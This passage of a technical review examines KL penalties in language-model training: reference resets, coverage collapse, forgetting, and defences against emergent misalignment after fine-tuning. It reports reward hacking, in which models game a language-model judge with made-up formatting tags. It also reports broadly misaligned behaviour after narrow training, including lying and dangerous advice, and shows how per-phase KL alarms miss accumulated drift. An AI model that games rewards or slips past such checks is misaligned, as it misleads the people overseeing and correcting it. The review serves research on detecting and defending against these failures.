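The optimum of one phase is the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then renormalised. A reset turns that optimum into the next reference, so the next phase multiplies by the same factor again:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta} = \pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta/k)}.$$

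Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_k$ is the model after $k$ phases. The last expression is the optimum of a single phase at strength β/k, so ten phases at β = 2 produce the same model as one phase at β = 0.2. This holds if every phase converges and the reward stays the same. If β differs between phases, the equivalent single phase has a 1/β equal to the sum of the phases' 1/β values.

In the running example, the instruct model gives an unsafe answer to the dangerous request 5% of the time, and a faulty reward scores unsafe answers one point higher than safe ones. At β = 2, each phase multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

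| Phases completed | Unsafe share | KL from the phase's own reference | KL from the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 51% | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.01 | 2.31 |

With the reference fixed at the instruct model, the unsafe share would have stayed at 8% however long training ran. When the reference is reset, the share reaches 89%, though no phase moves the model more than about 0.03 nats from that phase's reference, so an alarm set at 0.05 nats would never go off. The distances from all ten phases add up to only 0.21 nats, an eleventh of the 2.31 nats measured directly from the instruct model.

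Resets amplify whatever the reward favours. If the reward is correct and scores safe answers 1 higher than unsafe ones, the same ten phases lower the unsafe share from 5% to about 0.04%. With enough phases, the model puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, which is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues warned of. A stronger penalty only increases the number of phases this takes.

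### Evidence from long training runs

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used resets. NVIDIA trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A program could check the answers, so the reward did not depend on a learned reward model. The penalty was very weak, at β = 0.0001.

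When the team extended the first run, scores on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. At other times progress levelled off while the KL divergence suddenly jumped. In response, the team reset the reference model and continued training, over eight successive runs. The second run used the same settings as the first, and validation scores rose again. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding.

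The team attributes the stalled progress to the KL term coming to dominate the loss and shrinking the updates. Their runs can't confirm this, because each reset of the reference model also cleared the optimizer's state (the running statistics that scale every update), and either change could have restored progress. Later runs also added data, changed the reward and varied the number of answers per problem, so the final gains don't measure the effect of the resets alone.

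Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, offer a mathematical reason for resets. While training models to solve mathematics problems and check their own solutions, they saw the reward grow slowly once the KL divergence had nearly stopped rising. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r}].$$

With a fixed reference, the last term is constant, so the ceiling on the reward rises only if the divergence grows. But the rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so the last term is never negative. Once the divergence passes 1 nat, the ceiling is above the highest possible reward and no longer restricts it. Below that point, a smaller β would also let the divergence grow.

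### Resets against a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than weaken the penalty, which a developer could do more simply by lowering β. They used summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model served as the true reward, and a smaller one, trained on the large model's outputs, supplied the reward for training. The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The figures below are the percentages of summaries that the large reward model rated above the dataset's reference summaries.

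| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed penalty β worked as well as resetting the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues then kept the reference fixed but lowered the penalty to β/i in phase i, which gives each phase the same optimum as training with resets. This schedule did better than a constant β but not as well as the resets.

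After five phases, training with resets at β = 0.3 should roughly match training with a fixed penalty of 0.06, because the two share an optimum. The training rewards were similar at about that point, but the true reward was considerably higher with resets. A shared optimum doesn't guarantee the same result, since actual training stops before reaching it and the path it takes affects where the model ends up.

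Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. Just after a reset, the gradient is large and the reward climbs quickly. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the model settles in a flat region, where small changes to its weights hardly alter the reward. In their measurements, the training reward model was also more accurate in such regions. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, so the measurements are stronger evidence for their explanation than the proof is.

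The advantage of resets did not carry over to a second task, in which GPT-4.1 Nano judged how well models followed general instructions. At 0.5 billion parameters, resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed reference, but at 3 billion they scored 49.2% against 52.8%. At 1.5 billion, three complete repetitions gave 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% with resets and 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% without, so the averages are almost the same. Resets also made no consistent difference to DPO on the summaries. The evidence supports trying resets, though they may not help in every case.

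### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues make a different case for resets, based on coverage, which is how readily a model produces the best answers when sampled. For each prompt, they divide one by the probability of a best answer, which gives the average number of tries needed to get one. They then average this number over prompts. A lower average means better coverage.

Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic method from which PPO and GRPO derive, which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. They construct a case with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a starting model that needs at most six tries on average to produce a best answer. The model has a separate adjustable score for every answer, which rules out interference between answers. Training uses exact gradients, which rule out sampling noise, and a learning rate of at most 0.2.

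Even so, the number of tries rises during training to about $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the maximum reward and $c$ is a constant. The number of training steps needed is at least proportional to this. Average reward rises throughout, so the flattening can't be predicted from the reward curve. Sampling a few answers from the starting model and keeping the best would have solved the same problem immediately.

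Reward can rise while coverage falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability one sixth, a nearly-as-good answer has reward 0.9 and probability one half, and many worthless answers share the remaining third. REINFORCE changes each answer's score by its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The nearly-as-good answer's score rises more than the best answer's because it is more common. One update at a learning rate of 0.2 raises the average reward from 0.617 to 0.621 but lowers the best answer's probability from 16.7% to 16.6%. In the theorem's construction, this kind of decline becomes a collapse.

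A penalty for leaving the starting model does not prevent this. To finish within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, the model must be free to move far from the start, so the penalty weight β can be no larger than roughly $\varepsilon$. A penalty that weak takes effect too late. At β = 0.01, an answer's probability must fall by a factor of about 22,000 before the penalty term for that answer reaches 0.1 units of reward. A strong penalty would take effect sooner but hold the model near its start.

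Resets allow a strong penalty in every phase, because each phase only needs to improve the model slightly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if each of $T$ phases ends close enough to its own optimum, the final shortfall is at most $\beta\log(2C)/T$, where $C$ is the starting model's average number of tries. For most prompts, the model remains at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best answer.

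With ten phases and $C = 6$, the theorem's "close enough" condition is strict. Every phase must end within about 0.000008 nats of its optimum, and the theorem then protects at least 72% of prompts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that common practice takes only one to four gradient steps in each inner round of training. Their full guarantees also assume that training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, that the reward is a linear function of those features, and that the model answers in one go. Under these assumptions, the number of steps grows polynomially rather than exponentially as the permitted shortfall shrinks.

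The collapse theorem proves that a bad case exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary training runs into one. The "best" answer here is the highest-scoring one, which is the unsafe answer under the faulty reward in the running example, so a method that preserves coverage reaches the unsafe answer more reliably. The theorem is a reason to use resets when the reward is trustworthy. Otherwise, the comparison of true rewards by Ackermann and colleagues is more relevant.

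### What a reset gives up

After a reset, the distance from the reference no longer measures total drift, as the ten phases above show. The penalty also no longer pulls the model back towards the starting model's other abilities. If training damages an ability that the reward does not measure, a model with a fixed reference is still penalised for the change, at least on prompts where it shows. After a reset, the damaged model becomes the reference, so restoring the ability would itself be penalised. This follows from the objective, but the experiments above do not test how much ability is lost through resets, because they mainly score the kinds of task on which the models trained.

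The timing of a reset matters for the same reason, but in *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) one well-timed reset was not enough to keep a model improving. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its score on a competition benchmark, AIME 2024, was about to decline. They made that peak checkpoint the reference and continued training with penalties of different strengths (β). Penalties of β = 0.1 and below only delayed the decline. At β = 1, the model stayed stable but stopped improving.

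They also tried the original base model as the reference, and report in a footnote that performance quickly got worse. This weakens the case for always using the original model as the reference, since a penalty can pull a model back towards a checkpoint that was worse at the task. But the footnote gives no figures, and it concerns mathematics scores, not the wider abilities that a fixed reference might protect.

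A developer who resets the reference can still log the divergence from the initial model without penalising it. This requires keeping one more copy of the weights and occasionally running it on the current model's answers. Ackermann and colleagues plotted this divergence for their reset runs, so the measurement is practical. It is also better evidence of drift than the penalised divergence, because no penalty acts on it directly.

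In the running example, the log would show 0.13 nats after three phases, 0.87 after six and 2.31 after ten. The log restores the missing record, but it limits how far the model moves only if someone acts on it. A limit also has to be strict to help. Stopping before the total exceeds 0.5 nats would end training after four phases, when 28% of answers would already be unsafe.

The log also doesn't distinguish harm from progress. If the same model solved a hard mathematics problem 5% of the time and learned to solve it 89% of the time, the log would also show 2.31 nats. Lost abilities are even harder to see, because KL(new ‖ reference) is insensitive to behaviour that training removes. In the *ARMOR* experiments, stronger penalties greatly reduced this divergence but reduced KL(reference ‖ new) much less. A useful log would therefore include both divergences, on general prompts as well as training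 prompts, using answers from the first checkpoint to measure KL(reference ‖ new). This would answer the objection about the record, but the developer would still have to test the model's abilities.

### A reference that follows behind

A running average avoids sudden resets, but total drift can grow in the same way. Zhang and Ba analyse the gap $\delta$ between the current weights and the reference, assuming that the reward gradient $g$ and the outputs' sensitivity $\lambda$ change slowly. Along one direction in the space of weights, the gap follows

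$$\delta_{t+1} = (\eta - \alpha\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t + \alpha g,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\eta$ is the share of the old reference kept at each update. The gap is stable if $\alpha\beta\lambda$ is below $1 + \eta$, and it then settles at $\alpha g/(1 - \eta + \alpha\beta\lambda)$.

When the reference is fixed ($\eta = 1$), the model stops moving once the gap has settled. When $\eta$ is below 1, the reference keeps moving and so does the model, at $(1-\eta)/(1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda)$ times the speed it would have without a penalty. At $\eta = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 0.01$, that is half speed. The divergence from the reference stays level while the distance from the start keeps growing, so with a running average, as with resets, the distance from the start needs to be logged separately.

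Zhang and Ba found that a moving reference helped when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. The model's average score over seven datasets was 31.2% with a fixed reference and 34.8% with a running average. Computing the KL divergence from the most probable tokens, instead of only the sampled one, added a larger gain, raising the score to 42.3%. WARP, which also uses a running average but penalises whole answers instead of individual tokens, reached only 10.6%.

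On mathematics, their method raised the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries, so the higher accuracy did not reduce variety.

### Training without a KL penalty

Developers who drop the penalty argue that it slows training and that a model learning to reason at length has to move away from its starting point. *Scaling Up RL* replies that this applies mostly to pretrained base models. NVIDIA's team started from a model that could already reason coherently, and kept a small penalty for stability. When they tried training without one, the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, fell sharply early on. A penalty of β = 0.0001 reduced the problem, but so did DAPO's looser limit on raising the probability of rare tokens, which needs no reference model. Zhang and Ba found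 that they needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

Whether removing the penalty leads to reward hacking depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and judged the solution. The figures are the percentages of test problems the trained models actually solved.

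| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, removing the KL penalty did no harm and helped the smaller model. With the judge, training without the penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with it raised accuracy to 55.5%. In the judged runs without a penalty, Ackermann and colleagues saw models add unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags that got high scores from the judge. They conclude that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or a language model supplies the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter results come from single runs, and they did not tune β for these tasks, so the size of the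 gap is less certain than its direction.

A rule does not remove the problem completely. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the model trained without a penalty improved at every level of difficulty for 250 steps. By step 1,000, its accuracy on the hardest group had fallen from 15.2% to 14.3%, while the easiest group had continued to improve. Ackermann and colleagues regard this as a mild form of reward hacking, since improving on easy problems is the quickest way to raise the average. The drop is small, and accuracy on the hardest group was still above its initial 11.7%.

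The gradient penalty in the table is a proposed replacement for the KL penalty. At each step, the method computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to steer the weights towards flat regions. It uses no reference model, so it does not limit drift from any checkpoint. It could also fail where a reward is wrong over a broad, flat region, because it would steer the weights towards that region.

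## Holding later fine-tuning close to an aligned model

Many developers let customers fine-tune a finished instruct model. This training is usually supervised, meaning the customer supplies requests and the answers the model should learn to give, so there is no reward to exploit. However, the model may lose its safety training while it learns the customer's task. To prevent this, developers use the aligned model as the reference, which is the instruct model just before the customer's fine-tuning. In the running example, this model has an unsafe share of 5%.

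### Emergent misalignment

Harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as Cao and colleagues found, but narrow harmful data can change its behaviour more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for this pattern, in which a model learns a narrow bad behaviour and then behaves worse than its training data in a broad set of contexts.

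*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips have the same effect. An affected model may still refuse openly harmful requests, so testing only refusals can miss the problem.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across random seeds. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping early often avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it is still an open question why narrow data changes a model so broadly.

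### Penalties on outputs, activations and weights

The most direct defence adds a KL penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, use a loss of the form

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $y$ is the customer's answer, $\pi_0$ is the aligned model and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. With LoRA, the reference needs almost no extra memory, because switching off the add-on restores the aligned model.

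A simple case shows which changes this penalty blocks. Suppose the customer's data always contain a certain token at a certain point, and the aligned model gives that token probability $q$. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the loss is lowest at the probability $p$ for which

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{\lambda p}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability of a token that has a one-in-a-thousand chance under the aligned model rises to about 97%. A one-in-a-million token rises to 69% and a one-in-a-billion token to 48%, so an answer that needs five one-in-a-billion tokens would be correct only about 3% of the time. The penalty hardly affects answers that are already plausible under the aligned model, but it can prevent the model from learning a task whose answers are almost impossible under the aligned model.

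A second defence, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations, which Kaczér and colleagues measure at every fifth layer. The penalty does not distinguish changes that affect safety from changes that do not.

SafeLoRA works on the weights after fine-tuning has finished, and it needs an unaligned model as well as the aligned one. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of the unaligned model from those of the aligned model, layer by layer:

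$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

They then multiply the LoRA update for that layer by $VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. This favours the directions in which alignment training moved the weights most. The result replaces the original update if the two point in very different directions. Otherwise, the layer keeps its original update.

The unaligned model is usually the pretrained base model, which is freely available for many open models. Hsu and colleagues also tried an instruct model whose safety they had broken with harmful examples, and got very similar results. The choice still limits what the method can protect, because $V$ contains only the difference between the two models.

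Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, after which it failed to refuse 95.8% of harmful requests. SafeLoRA reduced this to 3.0%, the same as before fine-tuning. But the model learned nothing worth keeping from these examples, so discarding the update would have worked as well. They also fine-tuned the model on a mix of the harmful examples and 1,000 dialogue summaries, which is a better test. SafeLoRA lowered that model's failure rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while its score for summaries fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, still above the 34% from before fine-tuning.

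Some defences use a moving reference instead. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes Lisa as alternating between safety training and the customer's task, while penalising distance from the checkpoint at the latest switch. Small changes could accumulate under such a penalty, as they do with reference resets, so the safety training has to pull the model back.

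### How the defences compare

Kaczér and colleagues tested these defences on four datasets of insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples from each, then asked it 24 open-ended general questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. They also asked questions from the trained domain, where they wanted the bad behaviour to survive because that would show that a defence still lets the model learn a narrow task that departs from its earlier behaviour.

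Their fourth defence, interleaving, uses no reference model. It mixes ordinary harmless examples into the training data, and the amount added here equals 5% of the customer's data. The figures below are percentages of answers, averaged over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
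| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8 | 3.3 | 20.5 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |

The KL penalty removed most of the general misalignment but also almost half of what the model was supposed to learn. Interleaving kept the trained behaviour but left many incoherent answers. LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength tested. The KL penalty and interleaving gave similar results on a model with 32 billion parameters.

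The KL penalty interferes with learning the trained behaviour partly because of its strength. On insecure code, a penalty ten times weaker ($\lambda = 0.01$) still lowered general misalignment from 4.0% to 1.1%, and the model learned the trained behaviour as fully as it did without a penalty.

To measure how much the KL penalty hinders harmless customers, Kaczér and colleagues devised arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. When plus and times were swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0%. The 0% fits the calculation above, since the aligned model gives almost no probability to "4 + 2 = 8". With normal arithmetic, the penalised model did better, at 48% against 37%.

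The penalty did not hurt performance when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers are passages from a given text, so the aligned model may already have assigned them fairly high probability.

A later version of the paper adds a test with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, but only to 88% at a penalty strength of 0.1 and 78% at 0.3. At 1.0, it fell slightly, to 61%. The penalty therefore limits learning on school mathematics as well as on artificial arithmetic, though only slightly at 0.1.

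### The prompts on which the penalty is computed

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the customer's own training examples, where it directly opposes the change the customer wants. Turner, Soligo and colleagues computed it on data from outside the training domain. This was the only way they obtained a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere. Kaczér and colleagues report that this narrow solution fitted the training data less well, and that a little more training without the penalty made the misalignment broad again.

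Separate prompts can also be more useful in a penalty than as training data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation to protect its general behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment, and giving them more weight improved alignment only by worsening performance on the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples and DPO gave the two best trade-offs between alignment and task performance.

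One explanation is that a training example contains a single answer, while the aligned model gives a probability for every possible next token. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues this for its own penalty, which it computes on separate alignment data in the anchored order, with the aligned model first.

But the protection may not extend far beyond the chosen prompts. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too, including on capital cities and medicine. Only corrective examples about greatest common divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ranking of methods in this experiment is uncertain.

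This makes drift hard to interpret when it is measured only on the fine-tuning task. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine and a model that has become malicious in general can be equally far from the aligned model on medical questions. A large drift on those questions may mean only that the customer's training worked.

Drift on the task is related to drift elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a moderate to high overlap between the activation changes that narrow fine-tuning caused on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. This may explain why a penalty on the training examples also improved answers to general questions. The overlap is not complete, so a developer who needs to know how a model behaves outside the task has to measure it there.

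General prompts alone are not enough either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they used a system prompt to make it format its answers as Python strings, which resemble the training data. A similar weakness remained when they trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples.

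They did not test KL penalties, but a penalty computed only on ordinary conversation could leave the same gap. A sensible set of prompts would therefore include general questions, the task itself and general questions worded or formatted like the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment usually spreads most to the same kind of task in other subjects, so a model that has learned to be a bad tutor in one subject should also be checked as a tutor in others.

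### Protecting the first few tokens

A developer can choose which positions in the answer to hold close to the aligned model, instead of choosing which prompts. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The KL divergence from the aligned model was largest at the first few tokens, which often determine whether an answer begins as a refusal.

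Their method reduces the weight of a training token once the model has made that token more probable than it was under the aligned model. The weight is

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, given everything before it. Every weight starts at 1. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is about 0.02 at $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.89 at $\beta_t = 0.1$. The model can thus change the body of its answers much more easily than their openings.

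After full training on the harmful examples, compliance was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. The method suits refusals, but it may be less useful against emergent misalignment because bad medical advice can begin the same way as good advice.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives why the learning signal in alignment training concentrates on early tokens. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the rest follows with little further training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects the tokens to protect by comparing the aligned model's probabilities with the base model's. This comparison helps identify what alignment training changed, but later fine-tuning is still held close to the aligned model.

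### Faults that the penalty preserves

The main objection to all these penalties is that they also protect the aligned model's faults.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruct models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. Without a KL penalty, 28 of 60 measurements improved and 30 got worse. In a related test on two of the models, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 reduced the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points. Elcock and colleagues note that the penalty reduced beneficial changes as well as harmful ones, so halving the average change does not necessarily halve the harm.

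A KL penalty makes common faults harder to remove than rare ones. With the reverse order, removing a fault that appears in 5% of answers adds only about 0.05 nats of divergence, but reducing a fault from 90% of answers to 10% adds about 1.76 nats. The objection is therefore most serious for common faults, or when the penalty uses the anchored order, which is more sensitive to removed behaviour. A developer who knows of a fault can correct it before setting the reference model, or leave the affected prompts out of the penalty.

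Another solution is to penalise only changes that matter for safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) penalises movement of the activations only along a direction associated with safety. But it squares the movement, so it penalises a shift toward safety as much as an equal shift away from it.

BLOCK-EM, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, removes this symmetry. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a misaligned version of it and found 20 internal features that could both cause misalignment when strengthened in the original and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned version. During fine-tuning, they penalise a feature only when it moves past its level in the original model in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

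$$\max(0,\; z_\theta - z_0)^2,$$

where $z_\theta$ and $z_0$ are the feature's activations in the current and original models. A fault already present in the original can remain, but the penalty does not resist its removal.

BLOCK-EM reduced general misalignment by 93% across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code. The trained behaviour fell by about 4% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, a better trade-off than with a KL penalty. But misalignment gradually returned with more epochs of training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests suggest that the model came to rely on other features in the same layer that had a similar effect. A KL penalty is harder to bypass this way because it covers all the model's outputs, at least on the prompts where it applies.

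*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares broad and targeted penalties in a setting where a model picks up malicious tendencies from another model's outputs. A strong KL penalty lowered the misaligned rate to 3.6% but reduced task accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. A penalty on one internal direction, applied only outside a permitted band around the original model's value, lowered the rate to 6.5% without reducing accuracy.

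The same work illustrates why even a targeted penalty needs a reference. In a related test, the original model's value along the direction was −0.61. Penalising the distance from that value kept the model at −0.62, while penalising the distance from zero caused a large change, moving it to −0.02.

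## What distance from the starting model predicts

A developer who trains without a KL penalty can still measure how far the model has moved from its starting model, the checkpoint where that training began. This distance predicts forgetting fairly well within a single task, but it predicts reward hacking and new abilities poorly.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task often damages abilities that a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model, OpenVLA, on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct results and had no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated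 benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

The experiments used dozens of models trained with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method reached between accuracy on the new task and scores on the old ones. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, those scores fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Using 7 or 14 billion parameters instead of 3 billion did not improve the trade-off for SFT on the chemistry questions.

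Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network to study what determines forgetting, because they needed far more runs than large models allow. The network had already learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone, with about 500 runs per method, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(start ‖ new), the anchored KL, averaged over inputs from the new task. When they plotted forgetting against this distance, the runs from both methods fell on one curve.

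The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained in the small network.

| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Anchored KL, KL(start ‖ new) | 96% |
| Reverse KL, KL(new ‖ start) | 93% |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 80% |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 58% |
| Activation change, squared distance | 55% |
| Weight change, summed absolute values | 34% |

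Both orders of the KL divergence predicted about equally well, and much better than changes in weights or activations did. For the language models, the anchored KL explained 71% of the variance. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noisy estimates.

A correlation does not prove that distance matters, so the researchers changed the distance while keeping the training method the same. For each digit, they worked out which mix of correct labels was closest to the starting model's answers. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that SFT causes forgetting because of the answers used in training, at least in the small network.

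### Why reinforcement learning moves less

Many tasks have several correct answers, and a model can reach the same accuracy by moving a short or a long way from the starting model. For example, a question might have two correct answers, A and B. One model might learn by reinforcing its own correct answers, while another copies a teacher that always answers B.

| Model | A | B | Wrong | KL(start ‖ new) | KL(new ‖ start) |
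|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforces its own correct answers | 79% | 20% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Copies the teacher | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.20 | 2.16 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the one that copied the teacher has moved about twice as far by KL(start ‖ new) and more than three times as far by KL(new ‖ start). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the start. The theorem uses the reverse KL, but their best predictor was the anchored KL. They acknowledge that neural networks may not meet the assumptions.

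In reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, the model trains on its own current answers (on-policy training) and also learns from wrong ones. Either or both of these differences could explain the result. To separate them, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Models trained with the two on-policy methods moved less and forgot less, whether or not the method used wrong answers.

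*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on arithmetic puzzles, SFT raised its puzzle score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks, including safety tests, by an average of 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

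They explain the result using the two directions of the KL divergence between the trained model and the ideal model for the task, rather than the starting model. SFT minimises KL(ideal ‖ model), and reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ ideal). The SFT objective penalises a model for missing anything the ideal model does, so one might expect SFT to forget less.

Chen and colleagues simulated both orders with bell curves. The ideal distribution had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. A model with a single peak had to move it, and lost slightly less of the old knowledge under SFT's order (0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1) than under reinforcement learning's (0.70). A model that started with two peaks could move one and leave the other in place. Under reinforcement learning's order it did this and kept the old peak largely intact, while under SFT's order it lost 0.12. When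 the new task was very far away, the model forgot under reinforcement learning's order too. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the model with two peaks, which is plausible, but the simulation does not test it.

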